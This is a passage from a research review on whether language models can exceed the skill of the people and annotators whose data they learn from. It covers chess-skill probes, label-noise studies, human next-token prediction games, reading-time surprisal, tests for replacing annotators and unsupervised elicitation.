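| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Games that begin with twenty random moves look like games between very weak players, and the probe classified 99.4 per cent of them as low-skilled. The model then continued as a weak player would. Raising its internal estimate of the players' skill more than doubled its score, so it was already able to play better. This is an example, in a real network, of the weighting of writers described in the mathematical analysis.

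From a normal start, raising the estimate helped by less than 3 points. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training data was already better than the model could be. The model did not exceed its demonstrators, who included people rated above 2050, in either case. Telling a model to play well can recover ability that the context has suppressed, but these results provide no evidence that it can give the model new ability.

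### Invented experts

Abreu and colleagues chose which mistakes their simulated experts made, whereas ratings measure only how good players are. They took a network of real-world facts, such as who worked where, and gave all the people and places invented names so that no pretrained model could know the answers. Each expert received its own copy of the network with some facts made false, for example by replacing one country with another. The experts' text consisted of paragraphs of sentences in the form "The {relation} of {head} is {tail}". The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on these paragraphs with next-token prediction and scored it by the share of true facts it completed correctly.

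In the denoising experiment, every expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. With 100 experts, the model got more than 80 per cent right at a temperature of 0 but stayed close to 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 are spread over so many wrong answers that none gets as many votes. The number of experts is crucial because with only three, about half the questions (0.8³, or 51 per cent) have no expert who knows the answer.

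For selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 topics and made each expert accurate on some topics and ignorant of others. The experts knew just 1 or 10 per cent of the facts overall. An expert whose accuracy on a topic is s mentions a fact about it with probability

αs + (1 − α),

so at α = 1 experts never write about topics they know nothing about, and at α = 0.8 they mention one such fact in five. With enough experts, the model reached almost perfect accuracy, and it did better the closer α was to 1.

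Abreu and colleagues present selection as the answer to shared misconceptions, but it can fail even if experts only occasionally write about topics they don't know. Suppose one expert in 100 knows a topic perfectly and the other 99 all hold the same false belief. At α = 0.8, the group produces about 20 false statements for every true one, and the model will repeat the falsehood. True statements outnumber false ones only if α is above about 0.99. Abreu and colleagues describe replacing each unknown fact with a corrupted one but don't mention giving the ignorant experts a common error, so their result may be partly due to the experts making different mistakes.

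The generalization experiment used the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each expert now knew only one topic and made no mistakes. Each test question took two steps from different topics, so no expert could answer it. The training text included up to 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's topic, to teach the model what two-step questions look like.

| Method | Accuracy on two-step facts that no expert knew |
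|---|---|
| Guessing from how often answers occur | 20% |
| Training with all 80,000 examples | 34% |
| The same, with varied phrasing of the single facts | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step | over 60% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but the experts' knowledge limits how many there can be. Rephrasing the examples didn't help, and preliminary tests suggested that a larger model wouldn't help much either.

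The earlier example of the novelist's birthplace shows why writing out the intermediate step helps. Suppose one expert has written that the author of the novel *Orvane* is Tessel Brandt, and another that the birthplace of Tessel Brandt is Kell. To name the birthplace of the novel's author in a single prediction, the network must find Brandt and then use that result to find Kell. If it first writes "The author of *Orvane* is", it is continuing a sentence the first expert wrote, and the most likely next words are "Tessel Brandt". It can then write "The birthplace of Tessel Brandt is" and continue as the second expert did. Both predictions now imitate someone who knows the answer, which is why Abreu and colleagues say the method turns generalization into selection.

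If that were the whole explanation, though, accuracy should have been much higher. The models completed single facts almost perfectly, and if they got each of two steps right 98 per cent of the time, they would get both right about 96 per cent of the time. Something else must explain the gap, perhaps difficulty in setting out the right steps.

### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

Researchers in image recognition had already found that a network can be far more accurate than its training labels. The main test in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) used images of handwritten digits, with 100 random labels for every correct one. About a tenth of the random labels were right by chance, so of every 101 labels for a digit, about 11 were correct and about 10 named each of the wrong digits. The best network still classified 91 per cent of new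 digits correctly.

A classifier gives its top answer, as a language model does at temperature 0, so a lead of one label in 101 is enough for it to answer correctly if the network can detect that lead. Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that with K classes, evenly spread errors and unlimited data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten digits the limit is 90 per cent, just above the 89 per cent of labels that were wrong in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment.

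Getting that close takes a lot of data. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, their network needed about 2,000 correct labels with 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with 50. They also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits, and the networks still did well as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any other. But the noise never depended on the individual image, whereas a person is most likely to mislabel a badly written digit, and other people are likely to misread the same digit in the same way.

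In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues trained a small network on digits whose labels were wrong 80 per cent of the time, and the network's own error rate was 8.23 per cent. They concluded that a teacher's accuracy doesn't limit a network "provided the teacher's errors are random". They calculated that 60,000 of these unreliable labels carry about as much information as 1,148 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

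The same team then studied real experts, ophthalmologists who had graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors agreed on a photograph only 55.4 per cent of the time, and a doctor who saw the same photograph again gave the same grade 70.7 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from individual doctors being inconsistent, but some reflects lasting differences between doctors, which a simple average hides.

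Guan and colleagues compared several ways of using the grades. Three retina specialists set the correct answers for the test, discussing each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

| What the network learned | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Each doctor's opinion, averaged afterwards | 21.86% |
| Each doctor's opinion, with more weight for some doctors | 20.58% |
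| The same, with weights that depend on the photograph | 20.63% |

Knowing which doctor gave each grade removed about a seventh of the errors. A pretrained language model has that kind of information only when the context reveals something about the writer. Letting the weights vary with the photograph, the closest equivalent to sending each question to a specialist, didn't improve the results further. The team suspected that their doctors were too alike for it to help. They compared the networks with one another rather than with the doctors, so the study doesn't show that any network graded better than the people it learned from.

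Later researchers have trained language models on data containing wrong answers, including in weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced the errors for all problems of the same type. The score was the probability the model assigned to the correct solution, divided by the total it assigned to that solution and every wrong one the error-making program could have produced. A model that merely matched the frequencies in the text would score 50 per cent.

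With 86 million parameters, the models scored 59.0 per cent against random errors and 48.8 per cent against the false rule. The first score is slightly higher than the best possible predictor of the text would get, and it doesn't depend on a low temperature. The models could exceed that predictor because they fell short of the lowest possible loss, learning the method behind the right answers better than they learned thousands of unrelated mistakes. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer did not favour the right answers in this way.

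At a temperature near 0, the advantage over random errors should be larger, because the right solution only has to be more probable than any single wrong one. When Krestnikov compared it with just the wrong solution in the training text, the 86-million-parameter models preferred the right one 87.4 per cent of the time. A false rule gives the right solution no such advantage, because all the probability of error goes to one answer. One exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. The correct version scored 55.6 per cent against it, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result. Two experiments meant to show that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress failed to support that idea.

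Meaningless text does much less harm than either kind of error. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) mixed random tokens into the training text of models the size of GPT-2. When the random tokens made up 20 per cent of the data, the loss on ordinary text rose by only about 1 per cent. Gibberish, unlike a false statement in good English, is easy to recognise, so a model can learn to continue it with more gibberish while its other predictions barely change.

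### From controlled mistakes to ordinary writing

Researchers can identify causes when they set the errors by hand. Krestnikov kept the problems and the number of errors the same and changed only how the errors arose, so the difference between 59.0 and 48.8 per cent must come from that change. Causes are harder to identify in the chess experiment, because lowering the rating cap changes the players' strength, the variety of their moves and the number of games at once.

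These results are harder to apply to ordinary writing. Zhang and colleagues tried reading-comprehension questions whose answers are in a Wikipedia passage, and found that lower temperatures improved the scores of several pretrained models. But nobody had measured how well the writers of the training text would have done on those questions, so the test shows only that a low temperature helps. For open-ended writing, it isn't even clear what a vote would mean, because a hundred good essays on the same subject may not share a single sentence, whereas chess players in the same position choose among a few dozen moves.

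The researchers also made the errors of the invented experts and the random labels independent. Nobody designed the chess players' mistakes, and CSSLab could predict more than a quarter of the worst ones exactly. The benefit of a low temperature depends on the share of mistakes that people have in common. Chess has an engine to identify blunders and millions of games in which to count them, but most subjects that people write about have neither, so that share is much harder to measure there.

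## Comparisons of models and people at predicting text and results

Nobody has counted the mistakes in ordinary web text, but people can attempt the task a model is trained on, which is predicting what comes next in that text. Experiments can therefore test whether models do this better than people. People have mostly relied on arguments rather than experiments to address whether the task itself gets any harder than being a person.

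### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting all the text on the internet can require more intelligence than that of the smartest person who wrote any of it. Authors write down things they looked up, calculated or saw happen, and a predictor has to anticipate these without doing any of that.

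Yudkowsky wanted a clear case in which predicting a text takes more ability than writing it. His example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes, such as "8633 89 97". The author of that line picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute with a pencil. A predictor that has seen only "8633" has to find the factors. If it has learned only that a two-digit prime comes next, it can do no better than give each of the 21 candidates a probability of 1/21, for a loss of ln 21, or 3.04. If it can factorize and has learned that the smaller prime comes first, its loss is close to zero. A computer can still multiply primes a thousand digits long at once, but nobody knows a practical way for it to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky didn't expect any language model to manage that either.

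The proof that the best predictor matches the frequencies in the text doesn't account for how hard those frequencies are to work out. For example, the right prediction after "8633" is always "89", but only a predictor that can factorize can work that out. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, makes Cunningham's point about Venus using Tycho Brahe's records of Mars. A model would predict those records better if it found the law of motion that Brahe never found. The page says that this shows only what is possible in principle, and that models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

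Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your errors can play you on stage, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a trained model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. The model is a rule for what happens next, and the same rule can produce a genius or a fool, so a character's mistakes reveal little about the model's abilities. Janus also doesn't think human ability limits these models, and writes that "something which can predict everything all the time is more formidable than any demonstrator".

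The two descriptions differ on what happens when the model writes. A commenter under another copy of Yudkowsky's essay showed this with a cryptographic puzzle, and the same reasoning applies to the list of primes. A faithful simulation of the list's author would first choose two primes, multiply them, and then write the product. But training scores each token as a prediction of what somebody else wrote, and choosing primes in advance doesn't help to predict another person's product. The model will therefore write a plausible product and, unless it can factorize, follow it with two primes that don't multiply to it, whereas the author never gets a line wrong. So a model could predict the list better than anyone and still be worse than its author at writing one.

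In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Jan Kulveit agrees that the task has no human ceiling. But he rejects the conclusions Yudkowsky draws from this, that the task is harder than being a human and that models probably won't think as people do. He points out that human brains also make predictions, about what the senses will report next, and that this task has no upper limit either. He also argues that knowing what a loss function would reward tells us little about what a system with limited resources will learn. For example, people try to predict lottery numbers, but nobody judges human intelligence by how well they do.

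Kulveit's best point is that training could produce a model like Yudkowsky's actress, who knows more than the character she plays, but doesn't guarantee it. He divides errors into random ones, which no realistic predictor could foresee, and systematic ones, which are often easiest to predict by repeating the faulty steps that lead people to them. A model that predicts a misconception this way might have no correct version of the belief.

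Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection using a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no skill, since random play wins that often.

The list of primes shows that a model can, in principle, predict the next token better than people can, but it doesn't settle whether real models do, or whether a model that does will write anything better than people do.

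### A guessing game with people

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a website where players guessed each successive token of a random web page, seeing the right one after each guess. Sixty people, paid 30 dollars an hour, made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same collection of pages, and even a model with 125 million parameters, small by later standards, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

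Some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar way models split words into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, but they couldn't tell whether the excluded tokens had caused it or the remaining words suited people better. In an earlier experiment they describe, which used a podcast transcript, the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28 per cent of the time and GPT-2's guesses 36 per cent, so the model met Cunningham's crowd standard on that transcript.

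Training rewards the whole set of probabilities rather than the top guess, and for that the usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 3.04 is a perplexity of 21, the same uncertainty as choosing blindly among 21 primes. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so a second game asked 54 people to compare two tokens at a time. One was the real next token and GPT-2 had generated the other. Players chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent, that a given token was the real one. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives to token x, and y is the real one, then

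h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including y. With three tokens, if y seems twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and h(y) is 0.57. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the full sum from about ten comparisons for each passage, and adjusted the scoring so that players gained nothing by trying to spot GPT-2's style.

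People again did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, but this result is much less reliable than the first. It is based on 120 passages and assumes that all players would assign the same probabilities. The scoring also penalizes players who are bad at estimating probabilities, and some found it hard to understand. The result supports the conclusion that people predict worse than the model, but it is weak evidence of how much worse.

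### Good predictors can be poor writers

GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than the people it beat. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to cover all the plausible ones and keep track of every feature of the text that might help, whether or not a reader would care about it. (Those features include clues to who is writing, down to traits such as the author's gender.)

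A comment under Yudkowsky's essay adds that the loss counts every token equally. In a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya, readers care whether the model knows the country, but "capital" and "rainy" affect the loss just as much as "Kenya". Suppose a model's loss is higher than a person's by 3 on the one token in a hundred that states a fact, and lower by 0.05 on each of the other 99. The model's total loss is then 1.95 lower than the person's (4.95 − 3), even though the model gets the fact wrong more often.

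Even a model that has the relevant knowledge may not write it down. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) imagines a model that has solved alignment, the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. A user types "The solution to alignment is:". People who write that don't go on to give the solution, because nobody has one, so the best prediction is something else. Presenting the prompt as a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, because text that begins like that on today's internet wasn't written in 2050, and a good predictor will account for that.

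Another commenter, titotal, asked about a model trained on every chess game that people have played. To predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen it would need a brilliant understanding of chess, and it would then play like Carlsen and lose to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi answered that many texts give the outcome before the events. If game records named the winner first, a user could begin with "White wins" and let the model continue. By Bayes' rule,

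P(move | win) = P(move) × P(win | move) / P(win).

Suppose 80 per cent of players choose a move that wins for White 40 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent choose one that wins 80 per cent of the time. The better move then appears in a third of the games White won (0.16/0.48), so sampling from those games raises White's chance of winning from 48 to 53 per cent. Gains of this size can add up over forty moves, but the method only picks moves that people sometimes play. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play this way, which the formula allows but does not guarantee.

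Christiano suggests a more ordinary way to get at a model's knowledge, by having it predict a person thinking through a problem. The model then copies useful steps, which lead to a right answer for the same reason they do when a person takes them. This fits the gain Abreu and colleagues saw when their models wrote out the intermediate step.

### What reading times reveal

Psychologists can also study people's predictions by measuring how long they take to read each word. According to surprisal theory, the time a reader spends on a word grows with its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability of the word given what came before. If a model's word probabilities resemble a reader's, the surprisal computed from them should predict where the reader slows down.

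For years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse with 17 models of up to 66 billion parameters. They compared the models' predictions with the reading times of 181 people reading stories and the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In each of three model families, every increase in size made the fit worse. The reading times predicted from the larger models were too short for nouns, adjectives and especially names. For instance, a large model may give "Bohr" a probability of almost 1 after "the physicist Niels", while plenty of readers still pause.

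Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, traced the decline mainly to the amount of training. Most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and then got worse. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found the same pattern after removing the test passages from the training text, so earlier exposure to those passages doesn't explain it. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the pattern for brain scans as well.

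Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume models predict text better than readers do. A reader's eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, before the brain has had time to combine it with everything earlier in the text. Reading times may therefore depend mostly on how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. In data from 470 readers, these simple statistics predicted reading times better than statistics over longer stretches of text. A set of models also predicted reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions of text were closest to these statistics. If this explanation is right, reading times reflect a quick first expectation, and the same person might predict much better with a minute to think. The guessing game gave people time to think,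 so it is stronger evidence that models are better at predicting text.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found that large models still contain more human-like predictions in their internal layers. They extracted next-word predictions partway through each network, skipping the remaining layers. For the eye movements of people reading newspaper editorials, layers between a fifth and two fifths of the way through scored 17.8 on their measure of fit, compared with 10.4 for the last fifth. Slower responses, such as the time people take to choose between two possible next words, matched the later layers better. A model's output can thus move beyond human expectations while its internal layers still hold something like them.

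The decline with size isn't universal either. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same Chinese text and compared them with three sets of readers. The table shows how much each model improved the prediction of total reading time. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| What people read | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
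|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel and worst on the encyclopedia-style passages. This would make sense if the decline comes from models having learned more facts than readers know, because those facts help less with a made-up story. Zhu and colleagues tested a different explanation, closeness to simple word counts, which accounted for the results on the news and encyclopedia-style passages but not on the novel.

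### Predicting the results of experiments

Yudkowsky's examples of text that no author could have predicted include the results sections of scientific papers. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested something close to this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They altered the findings in abstracts of recent neuroscience papers, keeping them plausible, and paired each altered abstract with the original. Neuroscientists picked the version they thought was real, and the researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as a model's choice. The models were right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for the experts.

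The correct answer is what the experiment found, so the experts' own opinions don't limit the score as annotators' labels would. However, the model is compared with the average expert, and it gets full credit for preferring the true result by any margin, a leniency that Ziv and colleagues criticized in tests of grammar. A model that preferred the true result 55 to 45 every time would score 100 per cent, but if it chose between the two results by sampling at a temperature of 1, it would give the false one 45 per cent of the time.

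### Too accurate to pass for people

When researchers use models to stand in for human participants, a correct answer can be a fault. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023), Gati Aher and colleagues had models play the participants in several classic experiments. One experiment asks general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. People's guesses vary widely, but some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave answers far too accurate for the people they were simulating. The paper calls this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both received later training that rewarded helpful answers, so the distortion can't be attributed to next-token training alone.

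Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model imitate people better by training Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models did. Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, replied that Centaur lacks ordinary human limits. For example, it could repeat a string of 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Matching people's choices in one set of experiments evidently doesn't ensure that a model will share their limits.

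A model can be more accurate than the people it learned from and still be bad at predicting what they say. Suppose 30 per cent of people know that an adult has 206 bones and the rest all say 200. A model asked to answer as a random member of the public puts 99 per cent probability on 206 and 1 per cent on 200. It is far more accurate than the public, but its loss as a predictor of what people say is −(0.3 ln 0.99 + 0.7 ln 0.01), or 3.23, compared with 0.61 if its probabilities had matched the public's split.

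The absence of a human error is evidence that a model exceeds people only if the model's answer is also right. A model that gave 340 would avoid the human error but still be wrong. Nor does the presence of a human error show that a model can't do better. A model that gives 200 while playing a member of the public may have learned 200 as the correct answer, as Kulveit's account of systematic errors suggests, or may be imitating a mistake it could avoid, as Yudkowsky's account suggests. One way to find out is to ask again with a prompt that sounds like an anatomist.

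## Comparisons of models with human annotators

Counting or measuring can't settle whether a tweet is hostile or a summary is good, so researchers evaluate a model's labels by comparing them with those of human annotators. The result depends heavily on which annotators they choose and how they combine the answers.

### How the yardstick decides the result

A researcher can measure how often a model agrees with one annotator, with annotators on average, with their majority vote, or with an expert. Suppose three crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, label 100 posts as hate speech or not. All three label 60 posts correctly. On another 30, one worker slips and the other two are right, with each worker slipping on ten posts. The last ten are sarcastic, and all three workers misread them. An expert labels all 100 correctly.

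| Agreement with | Another worker | The majority vote | The expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the workers | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A model that always gives the majority's label | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| A model that is always right | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The first model does better than every worker in all three columns, although everything it outputs was already in the workers' labels. It doesn't repeat their individual slips, but it makes all ten of the mistakes they share. Without the expert's labels, the second model's results look like those of another worker.

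A majority vote also gives a careless annotator's label the same weight as a careful one's. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2026) tests methods from the study of exams, which estimate each annotator's ability and each item's difficulty from the labels alone. On six datasets with known answers, these methods were more stable than most alternatives but weren't always the best. They wouldn't help with the sarcastic posts, because they treat a post as easy when everyone agrees on its label.

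### ChatGPT against crowd workers

The best-known early comparison is by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They had ChatGPT and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by whether a text was about content moderation. Political science students they had trained supplied the gold labels. ChatGPT matched those labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did, and cost less than a third of a cent per label.

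As in the cases Cunningham described, amateurs set the human baseline and better-prepared people wrote the answer key, so ChatGPT could not score higher than the students. The accuracy figures also cover only texts that two trained annotators agreed on, which leaves out many of the hard ones.

Gilardi and colleagues also reported that two crowd workers gave the same label 56 per cent of the time, and two trained annotators 79 per cent. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97 per cent at 0.2. Both runs come from the same model and would share any misconception it had, so their high agreement shows that the labels are repeatable but is only weak evidence that they are correct.

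### Tests for replacing an annotator

A score of 80 per cent against a majority vote is hard to interpret, because individual annotators also disagree with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with each annotator in turn. They set one annotator aside and check, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees with more of the others. Let ρ(model) be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and ρ(annotator) the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model, so that ties count for both. The model wins against that annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that

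ρ(model) > ρ(annotator) − ε.

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of a model's labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd annotators and 0.2 for expert annotators. A model passes if it wins against at least half the annotators.

In the hate speech example, the model that gives the majority's label has a ρ of 1 against each worker's 0.9. The model that is always right only ties with each worker at 0.9, because it does better on the ten posts where that worker slipped and worse on the ten sarcastic ones. It would pass only because of the allowance. Calderon and colleagues prove that, in general, the best possible model by their measure outputs the annotators' majority vote on every item, including any mistakes the majority makes.

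On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some style of prompt. Results varied a lot even within a dataset. When describing photographs of skin lesions, for example, models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

This test requires the same annotators to label every item, and in many datasets they don't. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, get around this by drawing three human labels for each item, replacing one at random with the model's label, and checking whether the panel still agrees as well as before. They measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If R is the agreement among people and R′ the agreement after the replacement, the model passes when the data reliably show that

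R′ > R − 0.1 × (1 − R).

If human agreement is 0.6, for instance, the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35 per cent) when told to reason step by step, and in 95 (47 per cent) when each used its best style of prompt. A task can evidently be hard for a model even when people find it clear. In a task about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, at 0.90, but swapping in even the best model's label cut agreement to 0.61.

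One of the datasets, photographs of everyday things, came with an independent answer key. The average annotator was right 94 per cent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when annotators' mistakes are mostly slips, but it can't show whether the test works when annotators share a misconception. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to people and model limits any test based on human labels.

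These comparisons do not isolate what a model gets from pretraining. ChatGPT had gone through later training, as had all six of Calderon and colleagues' models and the commercial models that did best in the newer test.

### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Social scientists usually use labels to compare groups, and for that purpose the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 sentences from each of two parties' manifestos, and 30 per cent of each party's sentences are about the economy. A model labels the first party's sentences perfectly, but it labels a tenth of the second party's non-economic sentences as economic because of the party's vocabulary. The researcher then finds 30 per cent for one party and 37 per cent for the other, a statistically significant difference, although the parties don't differ and 96.5 per cent of the labels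 are right. Annotators who mislabelled a random tenth of all the sentences would be less accurate, at 90 per cent, but their labels would give about 34 per cent for both parties, and the researcher would correctly report no difference.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong research conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, which produced 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, and labels from the smallest about half the time. Tests using the models' labels missed real effects more often than they found false ones. How well people agreed on a task was unrelated to the risk of a wrong conclusion.

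Baumann and colleagues showed that by choosing among models and a handful of rephrased prompts, a dishonest researcher could produce a significant effect for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where none existed. A researcher who used only 100 human labels got a false positive about 10 per cent of the time. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20 per cent. The comparison treats the human labels as correct, so a model that was right where the annotators were wrong would be counted as making an error. The models also worked from written instructions, as an assistant does, so these results are limited evidence about pretraining alone.

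### Labels from a pretrained model alone

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did start from models that had only been through pretraining, mainly versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gets labels out of such a model without any annotators. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

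U = α Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts.

The first part of the score rewards labels that the model can predict from the other labels. For example, the claims "7 + 5 = 12", "7 + 5 = 13", "9 + 4 = 13" and "9 + 4 = 14" could be labeled true, false, true and false. Given any three of these labels, a model can infer that they track correct arithmetic, and might give the fourth a probability of 0.9. The sum of the log probabilities is then 4 ln 0.9, or −0.42. The labels true, false, false and true follow no rule the model would detect, so each might get a probability of 0.5, for a sum of −2.77. Labeling all four claims true would also be easy to predict, but the second part of the score rules that out because two different answers to the same addition problem can't both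 be right.

Nobody can try every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so the program searches for a good one. It starts with about eight randomly labeled examples, picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The researchers then put the finished labels into a prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

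| Task | Accuracy with gold labels | With one crowd worker's labels | With ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (questions about common misconceptions) | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

ICM nearly matched gold labels on the first two tasks. On the third it beat labels from real annotators, but the training data had one annotator's label per example, while the test's answer key was a majority vote of four. As the hate speech example showed, a model can match a majority better than a single annotator does just by avoiding individual annotators' slips.

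The result for the blogs is more interesting because the bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answer key didn't depend on annotators. Wen and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 60 per cent, about 20 points below the model's, from five freelancers who judged 100 pairs of posts. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but five people are a weak guide to how well people in general could do, or how well anyone could do with practice. The collection of blogs is also public and dates from 2006, so the models may have seen some of the posts in pretraining, perhaps with the bloggers' names. If memory isn't the explanation, the model learned a skill that nobody demonstrated, by picking up a pattern in how the bloggers wrote about their lives. This is similar to Cunningham's imagined case of a model finding a cycle that astronomers had missed.

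Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They paired up poems and always labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's idea of a good poem. ICM can bring out a concept the model already has, but someone still has to tell the model about a preference it couldn't have guessed.

In the largest experiment, a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant on those scores by reinforcement learning. On average the assistant did as well as one based on Anthropic's high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models graded the assistants, so this result depends on how accurately that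 model grades.

### Later tests of coherence

Much simpler methods work nearly as well. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models a few examples with random labels, which closed 53 to 93 per cent of the performance gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so most of the gain must come from showing the model what kind of question to answer. A second method, which reused the model's own predictions as examples for the next round and removed contradictions between them, closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap.

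The same team couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the official code. On the task about helpful replies, the labels reached about 75 per cent accuracy, then fell to 46 per cent as the search continued. A member of the original ICM team had replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. On the blogs, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the pretrained model was right about 75 per cent of the time with no examples, so its advantage over the five freelancers owed little to ICM. They also found that gold labels pulled ahead with about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000. Accuracy with gold labels rose by roughly 10 points, while the methods without labels mostly stayed the same or got worse.

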